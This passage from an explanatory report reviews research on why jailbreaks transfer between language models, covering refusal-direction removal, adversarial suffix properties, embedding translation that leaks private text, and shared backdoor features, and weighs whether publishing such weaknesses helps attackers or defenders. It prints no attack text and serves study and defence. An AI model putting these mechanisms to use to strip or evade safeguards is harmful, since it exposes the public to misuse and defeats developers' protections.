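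They also compared the models' geometry using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' representations of the same text point in the same direction, so rotating one model's representations changes the score. Centred kernel alignment measures how closely two models match in the way they arrange a collection of texts, and rotation doesn't affect it. The thirteen related versions scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity and above 0.99 on centred kernel alignment. Every pair of separately developed models scored below 0.05 on cosine similarity, but their centred kernel alignment scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99.

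Some separately developed models therefore seem to arrange texts in nearly the same pattern but along unrelated directions, much like the two models in the derivation. The highest pattern scores may be inflated, because they come from only 100 texts and Gröger and colleagues showed that chance agreement can inflate scores of this kind. That doubt doesn't apply to the very low direction scores, which the explanation mainly depends on.

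Transfer between closely related models is a practical concern because many companies build products by training an open-weight model further. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the base model's representations can be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, whether a jailbreak will transfer to a model derived from it.

### Why image jailbreaks behave differently

To extend this account to the image jailbreaks, Gupta and colleagues argue that an attack on a picture works much like an attack on representations. The derivation might otherwise lead one to expect these attacks to transfer, since a picture is an input and attacks on pictures do transfer between image classifiers. But in many vision-language models, one part extracts features from the picture and another, called a projector, converts them into a form that the language model can use. Each vision-language model learns its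 own projector, so a picture reaches the language model through a conversion that no other system uses, while text reaches it as a sequence of standard fragments.

Their measurements support this. Just after the projector, no two of the vision-language models represented pictures in similar directions. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented them in similar directions again. When the researchers removed the mismatch by making the attack at a point beyond the projector, the attack transferred. An outside attacker could not do this to a commercial service, because users can submit a picture but cannot choose how the system represents it internally.

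The argument stretches the original distinction. If two vision-language models gave identical answers to every picture, an attack on the picture would transfer perfectly whatever their projectors did, as in the derivation. The failures must mean that these models respond differently to the same altered picture. Mismatched projectors are a plausible reason, but the rotation argument alone does not prove that they are the cause. Other researchers have made altered pictures that do transfer between such models, using different methods or aiming at different results. Gupta and colleagues say it remains unclear which of these differences is decisive.

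Mismatched connections between components could act as a natural defence against transfer, but this protection may be fragile because it depends on companies continuing to build their systems differently. The experiments behind this suggestion covered only models assembled with projectors, whereas most leading commercial models are trained on images and text together from the start.

### How the two explanations fit together

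Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer between models with similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues found that attacks can fail completely between models that behave identically. Both findings can hold because the studies define similarity differently. Angell and colleagues' measure is based on nearest neighbours, which depend only on the distances between representations. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves those distances unchanged, so two models that differed only by a rotation would score a perfect 1, even though an attack on the representations of one would keep only about 1% of its effect on the other.

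A text jailbreak can transfer between models whose internal representations are oriented differently, because each model converts the text into its own coordinates. If two models interpret the text in the same way, both will encode the same misleading cues, even if they do so along different directions. An attack on representations skips this conversion and supplies numbers that have the intended meaning only in the source model.

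Knowing that models arrange texts in similar patterns is not enough to build a working internal attack on a second model. An attacker would also need to know how the two models' internal coordinates correspond. Researchers can estimate that correspondence when they have access to both models, as Armstrong and colleagues did to transfer their tools. But an attacker with full access to an open-weight model can already alter it directly. People who use a commercial model through the company's service cannot change its internal representations, so the main risk there is that a shared property helps them write more effective attack text.

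### What a text attack has to change inside the target

A text jailbreak can still fail on a model that interprets it much as the source model did. Research on adversarial suffixes, nonsense strings like those Zou and colleagues' search produced, has identified some of the reasons. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open-weight models. It then looked for features that distinguished the suffixes that transferred to other requests or other models from those that did not.

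Their analysis relies on a model's refusal direction, which they calculate by subtracting its average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones. The further a request's representation lies along this direction, the more the model treats the request as something to refuse. They found three features that went with successful transfer:

- The request on its own lay less far along the refusal direction, so there was less refusal to overcome.
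- The suffix pushed the representation a long way back along that direction. If a request measured 8 units without the suffix and 3 with it, the push would be 5.
- The suffix also moved the representation sideways, in directions unrelated to refusal. This mattered less, and how much it mattered varied between models.

Similarity in meaning between two requests is a poor predictor of whether a suffix will work on both. Ball and colleagues checked 990,000 combinations of a suffix, the request it was made for and a different request on the same model. Similarity in meaning accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in whether the suffix worked on both requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. A developer therefore cannot assume that a suffix discovered on one dangerous subject will work only on requests about similar subjects.

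These results fill a gap in the explanation based on similarity. A suffix that pushes the source model far from refusal may still push a target model far enough, even if the target responds to it less. That would explain why strength on the source model predicts transfer, and why attacks on robust models in the agent competitions carried over to weaker ones more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on a small scale. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of two models, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. They also used their findings to raise the success rate of existing attacks, which suggests that at least some of the features cause transfer rather than just correlate with it.

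Other kinds of jailbreak may work through a similar mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted an internal direction associated with one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. Successful jailbreaks also noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. If the same is true in many models, a text that weakens this signal in one has a good chance of weakening it in another.

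Researchers do not agree that there is one mechanism, however. Angell thinks suffixes may work by interference. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a string of nonsense might disturb the refusal direction by activating many overlapping concepts at once. Angell doubts that this explains role-play jailbreaks, which were the most successful attacks in the study. Those jailbreaks read as ordinary language and may succeed by giving the model a reason to comply. If so, a company that made its refusal direction harder to disturb might stop suffixes but not role-play jailbreaks.

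### Applying this to commercial models

None of these experiments tested attacks on a current commercial model. The largest models that Angell and colleagues used had 70 billion parameters, and the newest of them came out in 2024. The separately developed language models that Gupta and colleagues tested had at most about 15 billion parameters, and those that Ball and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion. Developers have since put much more work into making models resist jailbreaks, and Angell said in the talk that suffix attacks no longer work well on most models. The relationship between similarity and transfer might be stronger in larger models, as results from the 15 pairs of larger models tentatively suggest, or improved safety training might have weakened it.

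The researchers also tested the models without the external safeguards that surround commercial products, so transfer between two models does not imply transfer between two products. Angell and colleagues argue that a company cannot fix the problem by strengthening refusals alone, because the weakness lies in the representations. They recommend separate classifiers that the company can inspect and update independently. These classifiers are often language models too, so they might share some weaknesses with the models they protect, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

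FAR.AI found that the same expert-built attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of four commercial products and none on the other two. Similarity between the models probably explains little of this difference. If the four models are about as similar to one another as the language models that Koepke and colleagues compared, the difference must come mostly from safety training and external safeguards.

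Similarity could matter more between two products that are both well defended. A jailbreak that breaks one of them must be strong, and strength best predicted transfer in these experiments. Whether it also breaks the other would then depend mainly on how similar the two models are. Outsiders cannot measure this similarity because the companies do not reveal their models' representations. Two companies could measure it without exchanging parameters or harmful material by running the same harmless prompts through their models and comparing only the lists of each prompt's nearest neighbours.

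## Have findings about shared internal structure helped attackers or defenders?

These findings have helped both attackers and defenders. Attackers have gained most where a model's parameters are public, because they can use knowledge of its internals to remove its safeguards. Defenders have used similar knowledge to strengthen refusals and detect hidden behaviour, but mostly in laboratory tests on small and medium-sized models. Researchers have counted modified models and software but not victims, so the amount of harm that has followed is largely unknown.

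*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, anticipated that such findings could help both attackers and defenders. It also noted that findings about one model may not hold for others, which is a difficulty for both sides.

### The refusal direction

The best-known finding concerns the refusal direction, which separates a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied it in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The finding made it easier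 to remove safeguards from models whose parameters are public.

The models share this arrangement, but each has its own refusal direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined twelve models, made by repeating the same further training on each of three base models with four different random seeds. Removing a model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve. But no single combination of layer and text position produced a direction that passed the researchers' tests for usability in more than five of the models. Someone who knows about refusal directions therefore still needs access to the internals of each model they want to alter, which fits the geometric limit on transfer described earlier.

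Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated detecting a harmful request from refusing it, so a jailbroken model may still detect the harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, though all of them shared some features.

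This complexity doesn't seem to offer much protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) removed a single direction from each of four models. The other directions did not act as a backup, and the success rate of 200 harmful prompts rose sharply.

### What attackers gained

Arditi and colleagues judged that their method only "marginally lowers the bar" and did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's parameters, because people were already removing safeguards from open-weight models by training them further. Data on "uncensored" models, which have had their safeguards removed, support part of this argument. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, found that the number of new ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face began to rise in April 2023, more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published.

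A much larger increase followed the release of easy-to-use software. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. For the first 22 months, people published about 89 a month. In November 2025, about 17 months after Arditi and colleagues' paper, a free tool that automates the removal of refusal directions came into use, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The tool probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. It accounted for just over half of the new models, and people were still making roughly 155 a month by other means, well above the earlier rate.

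It is less clear whether the tool led to more harmful use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. But the number of new applications began to climb faster in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links that growth to Ollama, software that makes it easy to run models on one's own computer.

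These figures describe what people built, but not how often anyone used the applications or whom they harmed. Download counts don't show this either. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but researchers and hobbyists download these models too. There is good evidence that the published finding about the refusal direction became a working tool, but little evidence about how much harm the tool has added.

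### Making refusal harder to remove

Defenders have used the same finding to change how models learn to refuse. Some earlier methods train a model to keep refusing even when one refusal direction is missing. Coalson and Hong wanted models to have several independent ways of refusing, so that the failure of one would not matter. Their training method repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
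2. Block that direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

In tests of the method on five models with six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, and each model's rate was at least 90% lower than before the training. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. All six attacks changed the prompt, which users of hosted models can also do. Someone with the model's parameters could instead retrain it, so these results are more encouraging for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

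Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that refusal becomes concentrated in so few directions because the refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example then pushes the model's representations in much the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of changes is spread. For the first words of the refusals in a training set, it has a simple formula:

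stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 1/0.25 = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of refusals, it is only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Variety therefore helps only if the openings are reasonably balanced.

The formula describes the training data, so Labunets also had to test whether varied openings changed the model itself. Labunets trained separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and stopped training each copy when it refused at least 60% of the questions. Removing a single refusal direction then had less effect on the copies trained with more openings.

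Developers could make this change easily by rewriting the refusals in their training data. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions at once. Labunets also concludes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Translating embeddings

Work on the shared geometry of text embeddings created a more direct risk, because the finding was itself a way to extract private information. Researchers could already recover text from embeddings when they knew which model had produced them. Jha and colleagues' translation method removed that requirement. An attacker with a stolen database of embeddings would need only a model of their own to translate into and some general knowledge of the contents, such as the language.

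The database would also have to be fairly large. For one pair of models, 92% of translated embeddings were closest to their true counterparts when the translator was trained on 1 million embeddings from the unknown model. That fell to 81% with 50,000 embeddings and 1% with 10,000.

The amount of private information leaked depended heavily on the models and the kind of text. In a test on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, the researchers reconstructed approximate text from the translated embeddings. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. This information included people's names, financial details and lunch orders.

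Results on medical records were weaker. The researchers looked for the ten disease descriptions closest to each translated record, out of 2,673. For pairs of embedding models with different underlying designs, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. Comparing the embeddings directly, without translation, gave 3% to 20%. For pairs with the same underlying design, direct comparison worked better than translation, so translation gave an attacker no advantage there.

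Companies can learn from this work that stored embeddings need about as much protection as the documents they represent. Added protection does not help once someone has stolen a database, since updating the embedding model would not change the stolen copy. Jha and colleagues used existing research datasets, so their experiments show that such an attack is possible but not whether criminals use it.

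### Features shared by different backdoors

Research on backdoors has so far favoured defenders. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Defenders often don't know the trigger, so a method that recognises only one backdoor is of limited use. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) examines six open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters for internal features that different backdoors have in common.

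The researchers first gave the same triggered prompts to a clean copy and a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks representations into labelled features, to find the ten features that differed most between the two copies. They did this for three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested those five features on four other backdoors.

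Suppressing one of the five features reduced the success of one backdoor by 96% and of another by 79%. The first made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and the second made it give dangerous advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country. Suppression worked less well against a backdoor inserted by editing the model's parameters directly. Suppressing the best single feature reduced its success by only 42%.

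Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to prevent backdoors from forming by blocking the shared features during training. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, it barely affected the country backdoor, whose success rate went from 32% to 29%.

Detection was less reliable. The researchers trained a detector on one backdoor and applied it to the others without adjustment. Its scores on the six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector this weak could help decide which models to examine more closely, but it would miss too much to be the only check.

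All of these methods need access to a model's internals, and finding the features also requires a clean copy for comparison. The models had separate feature dictionaries, so a defender would have to repeat much of the work for each model. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might use the findings to design backdoors that avoid the monitored features. The weaker results on the directly edited backdoor suggest this could be feasible. The researchers argue that the work is still mainly defensive because the backdoor methods they used were already public. They released their analysis code but withheld the backdoored models and the data used to create them.

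### A mechanism common to different jailbreaks

Ball and colleagues provided the earlier evidence that different jailbreaks work in a similar way inside a model in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven open-weight models. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated the average difference between the model's representations of requests with and without the jailbreak, which gave them a direction for that type. They then subtracted the direction while the model responded to other types of jailbreak.

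The test included only attacks that had previously succeeded, so the success rate without any intervention was 100%. The table gives the average success rates after the intervention for the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak direction | After subtracting a random direction | After subtracting a jailbreak direction with its harmfulness component removed |
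|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 56.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61.3% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 71.4% | 6.6% |

A direction from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others, including nonsense suffixes, and worked far better than a random change. The last column helps to explain why. On three of the models, removing the part of the direction related to harmfulness made the defence much weaker, so a large part of what the jailbreaks shared was that they made requests seem less harmful to the model. On MPT 7B, removing that part made almost no difference, so those jailbreaks must also have shared something else.

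The defence lowered the models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models and by 16 points for Qwen, the model on which it worked best. Ball and colleagues applied the defence at one fixed strength and suggest that tuning it could reduce the loss.

The same directions can also help an attacker. When the researchers added a jailbreak direction instead of subtracting it, they could make a model comply with harmful requests, though this requires control over the model's internals. Ball and colleagues accept that their results might help people design better jailbreaks in the short term, but they consider a thorough understanding of jailbreaks essential to preventing them in the long term.

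### Using transfer to screen prompts

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a defence. Jailbreaks that work on a large model often produce unsafe answers from a very small one too, so a company can try each prompt on the small model before sending it to the large one.

In the main tests, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters wrote 20 draft answers to each prompt. A separate classifier checked these drafts, which the user never saw. If more than 15% were unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system rejected the prompt. Otherwise, it passed the prompt to the large model.

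Cai and colleagues compared this with using the same classifier to check the prompt alone. With the better of the two small models, screening reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for nonsense suffixes but under 8% for a method that produces more natural text. Compared with checking the large model's finished answer, screening reduced the share by 17.4% on average, but the results varied so much that it probably did worse in some cases. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while waiting for the large model's full answer could take minutes. It accepted 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the other two approaches.

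This defence needs only the text of the prompt, so even a company that builds its product on another developer's hosted model could use it. However, the large models in the tests were older open-weight models, such as Llama 3 70B. A small model may also fail to understand a complicated or disguised request, and its drafts would then be harmless nonsense. Attacks that rely on ciphers transferred poorly in Angell and colleagues' experiments, so they might get past this kind of screen, but none of the three attack methods in the study relied on ciphers.

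### Why open-weight models are more exposed

Knowledge of a model's internals is most useful to someone who can inspect or change them. Normally, only the developer of a hosted model can do this, so defenders get most of the direct benefit. The developer can also replace the old version for every user.

Attackers have the same access to an open-weight model as its developer, and they can keep using an old version if a new one is better protected. Removing an uncensored model from a website does little to stop it spreading. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers.

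The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described protections for open-weight models as immature. It cited some evidence that developers can prevent misuse more robustly by filtering harmful topics out of a model's initial training data. The model would then know less about those topics, so it would have less to reveal even if someone removed its refusals. The update also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who turns to an uncensored model gives up relatively little capability.

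Against hosted models, findings about internals help attackers mainly by showing them how to write more effective prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model, and Coalson and Hong found that all six of their jailbreaks weakened it, by as much as 83%. An attacker could use an open-weight model to learn what kind of text has this effect, then try similar text on a hosted one. But attackers don't need the finding to write effective suffixes, since people were doing so before anyone had described the refusal direction. For hosted models, the evidence in these studies comes from researchers' own experiments, not observed attacks.

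A hosted model would lose much of this protection if its parameters leaked. Labunets notes that insiders or outside attackers could steal them, and anyone with a copy could then remove the model's refusals as easily as those of an open-weight model.

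## When does publishing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a weakness tends to help defenders more than attackers if attackers already know about it, or soon would, and if defenders can develop and distribute a fix easily. When many models share a weakness, attackers are more likely to find it on their own, but it is also harder to fix completely. The balance therefore depends heavily on how many of the affected developers respond.

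*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for weighing how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to cause harm against how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding could fail this test and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

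A paper gives attackers little if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover a weakness themselves or learn about it from each other. Researchers sometimes also argue that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others.

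Attackers must also find a paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out before they can use it. Sometimes they can use defensive research to help an attack, for instance by studying a detection system to learn how to avoid it. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their work on backdoors.

The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone shifts with what researchers release, since an insight matters most to skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it alone, while code matters most to less skilled ones. According to *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003), the creator of Slammer, a computer worm that spread in 2003, used as a template attack code that a security researcher had released with a warning about the flaw. The surge in uncensored models after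 the release of easy-to-use software fits the same pattern. AI agents that can write software from a paper's description have probably widened the zone since 2020.

### What defenders gain

If defenders don't already know about a weakness, publishing it can alert them or help them find a fix. The value of publishing then depends on how many people start working on the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard that fix is to distribute. A superficial change may be enough, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. A website's operator can fix it for every visitor at once, but other fixes require many people to act.

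Ordinary software does well on most of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them without help. At the other extreme, a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours build better shelters.

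Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed the habit of openness from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. They argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which can't be patched like software. A system to detect synthetic speech might require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

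The paper's argument mainly concerns people who use AI to exploit others. A jailbreak exploits the AI system itself, which a company can change without changing anyone's social habits. The paper's framework therefore fits jailbreaks better than its conclusion does. A weakness in one company's hosted model may be much like an ordinary software flaw, but a weakness in many companies' models is more like a flaw in master-keyed locks, another of the paper's examples.

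### The master-key dispute

In a master-keyed building, each ordinary key opens one door or a few, and a master key opens them all. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a security researcher at AT&T Labs, worked out how someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. The method took little skill and left no evidence, and nearly all mechanical master-key systems were vulnerable in principle. Blaze explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Owners could reduce the risk by buying one of the few resistant designs or by dividing a building into separate systems.

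Blaze first told locksmiths, police and security specialists privately. Within months, a draft of the paper leaked online. AT&T decided secrecy was no longer possible and sent an alert to law enforcement agencies across the United States. In a New York Times report, *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Schwartz (2003) described how a lock expert gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. Blaze told Schwartz that nobody could know whether criminals already had the method, so publication at least put both sides on an equal footing.

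Many locksmiths were furious. Their main argument, as Blaze later summarized it, was that repairs would be so troublesome and expensive that everyone was better off if few people knew about the weakness. Len Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, explained the trade's case more fully. Security professionals generally thought that customers were poor judges of their own risks, and most customers would not pay for better locks. The lock was also rarely the easiest way in. Sassaman had once tested a company's building with a hand scanner and fairly secure locks, and he got inside using a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife. He doubted that the paper would improve security much in practice.

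An instructor at the lock manufacturer Schlage gave some support to the point about cost. He told Schwartz that builders often rejected keys that were harder to copy, even though these keys added only 1% to 2% to the cost of each door.

Blaze replied in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that the trade had reportedly known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Resistant designs had failed commercially because buyers did not know why they might need them. Schneier made the same argument in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003) and added evidence that some criminals knew the method. In 1994, a thief made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth $1.5 million.

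Some letter writers complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. These complaints are compatible if "everyone" means locksmiths, though Blaze found the combination absurd. The Schlage instructor taught the method in class, while the lock expert said security managers had never heard of it. Publication probably made the most difference to building managers and amateur thieves, and the least to locksmiths and experienced burglars. Neither side gave figures for break-ins or replaced locks, so the dispute doesn't establish whether defenders or attackers gained more.

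Schneier also argued that customers deserved to know the risk even if no better lock existed, because they could then decide against master keys. This argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A building's owner bears much of the risk from its locks, but the victims of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken model may never have used the model, so informing its customers might not make those victims any safer.

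### Details, ideas and attention

How much a publication reveals is not always obvious. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguished several kinds of information hazard:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.
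- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out an especially effective option, even if the information is already public.

The exact text of a jailbreak is a data hazard, while an explanation of why it works on many models is an idea hazard. As a precaution, researchers often publish the explanation and withhold the text, but FAR.AI's results suggest that this may leave much of the risk.

A paper that contains nothing new can still create an attention hazard by pointing attackers to the most useful techniques. Attackers face a long list of published techniques, most of which no longer work on the best-defended models. A review of public sources that identified the few that exploit a shared property could save attackers a great deal of searching.

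Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. Clumsy attempts at suppression can also signal that a secret is valuable, and restrictions on information have often served special interests. He left open whether society should steer research away from dangerous subjects or defend free inquiry without exceptions. His categories help researchers identify what a paper might reveal, but not decide whether to publish it.

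### One model or ten

People are more likely to independently discover a weakness that several models share than a quirk of one model, because they might find it while studying any of the affected models. If they use an open-weight model, they can find it without any company noticing. Keeping a shared weakness secret therefore gives less protection. Publishing it also reaches more defenders, including every affected developer, the companies that build products on their models, and outside researchers who might find a solution.

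However, a working attack may also reach more systems, and no single owner can repair them all.

A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects can combine. Suppose that while only a few attackers know about a weakness, they cause 2 units of harm a month through each vulnerable model, and that publishing the weakness raises this to 10. If nobody publishes it, no developer notices it for a year. If researchers publish it, the developers who respond take a month to fix it, and the others leave it in place all year.

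| Harm over one year (invented figures) | One model, which its developer fixes | Ten developers' models, of which four get a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Without publication | 2 × 12 = 24 | 10 × 2 × 12 = 240 |
| With publication | 10 × 1 = 10 | (4 × 10 × 1) + (6 × 10 × 12) = 760 |
| Effect of publishing | 14 units less | 520 units more |

The six unrepaired models account for 720 of the 760 units of harm. With these figures, publication would reduce the total only if at least nine of the ten developers fixed their models.

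The result also depends on what attackers already know. If they were causing 7 units of harm a month per model before publication, the total without publication would be 840 units, and publishing would reduce harm even with four fixes. The break-even point is about 6.3 units a month. A researcher who can show that attackers already use a weakness widely therefore has a much stronger case for publishing it.

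The effect of publishing also depends on which developers fail to act. Some companies' models are already easy to jailbreak by other means. If all six unrepaired models were in this group, publishing one more weakness might add almost no harm on those models. On the other four, publishing would reduce harm from 96 units to 40. But fixing four models would prevent little harm if attackers could switch to one of the other six.

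Telling only the developers would do better than either option in the table if the same four fixed their models after a month and the secret held. The total would then be (4 × 2 × 1) + (6 × 2 × 12) = 152 units. But Blaze's experience suggests that the secret might not hold for a year. Schneier also argued that software vendors rarely bothered to fix flaws before researchers began publishing them routinely, so private notice may put less pressure on companies.

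### Can developers patch a model?

The calculation assumes that a developer who responds can fix the weakness. Some researchers doubt this, because the weakness may lie in the model's parameters or representations, which are expensive to change, with uncertain results. If developers could not fix it, publication would do little for defenders beyond warning them.

One reply is that a company can block an attack without removing the weakness behind it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on three language models, each with a separate classifier that checked incoming prompts. Their most effective method had three steps:

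1. Collect one successful example of each jailbreak strategy. The test covered six strategies.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy.
3. Retrain the classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests. Much of the benefit came from the generated attacks. The average attack success rate across both groups was about 1.3% with them and 12% without them.

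Those models are now old, but a more recent system has used a similar approach with real customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter run by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training samples, checks them and retrains the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, by the company's own standard, without staff having to take over. The threats included new kinds of harmful content as well as new jailbreaks.

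Sangfor's staff look for new attack techniques in recent research papers and security forums, among other places, so published descriptions and examples of attacks help their defence directly. An explanation of a shared weakness might help less until someone turned it into sample attacks, but defenders could do that themselves.

Filters need regular updates because they often miss unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one widely used filter blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts disguised with three jailbreak methods that were new to it. Even a continuously trained filter misses some unsafe content. The one in *DARWIN* (2026), which trains against an evolving automated attacker, caught 95.0% on average across nine sets of tests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a more than 50% chance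 of succeeding within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but a company that relied on such a filter would also need to detect and block people who kept trying.

Filters can also slow responses and reject harmless requests, as *JPU* (2026) notes. Attackers can target the filters themselves, as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) demonstrated. The paper withheld details about weaknesses in safeguards in use at the time. Anthropic reproduced the attack, and its preliminary analysis suggested that training a filter on examples of successful attacks may help it recognise new ones.

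Peng and colleagues write that rapid patching is likely to work only if the company notices an attack before it does much damage. This is more realistic when misuse requires a long series of exchanges. A patch comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm. Attackers who know how the company responds may also design attacks that exploit its method.

The claim that developers cannot patch models is therefore too strong for hosted models, where a company can block many attacks within a day or so of identifying them. But blocking one kind of attack leaves the shared property in place, and other kinds may exploit it. The modified attacks in Peng and colleagues' test were versions of strategies the classifier had already encountered, so the test did not show whether it would stop an entirely new strategy that relied on the same internal weakness.

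Faster patches would also make little difference in the ten-model example if they came from the same four developers. Patching in one day instead of a month would reduce total harm after publication only from 760 units to about 721. Getting filters to the other six would reduce harm far more. Developers could help each other by sharing examples of attacks, since a filter that reads prompts does not depend on the internals of the model it protects. A company could then prepare for an attack that had so far appeared only on a competitor's model. Filters would still not protect open-weight models.

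## How has biology reviewed research that could be misused?

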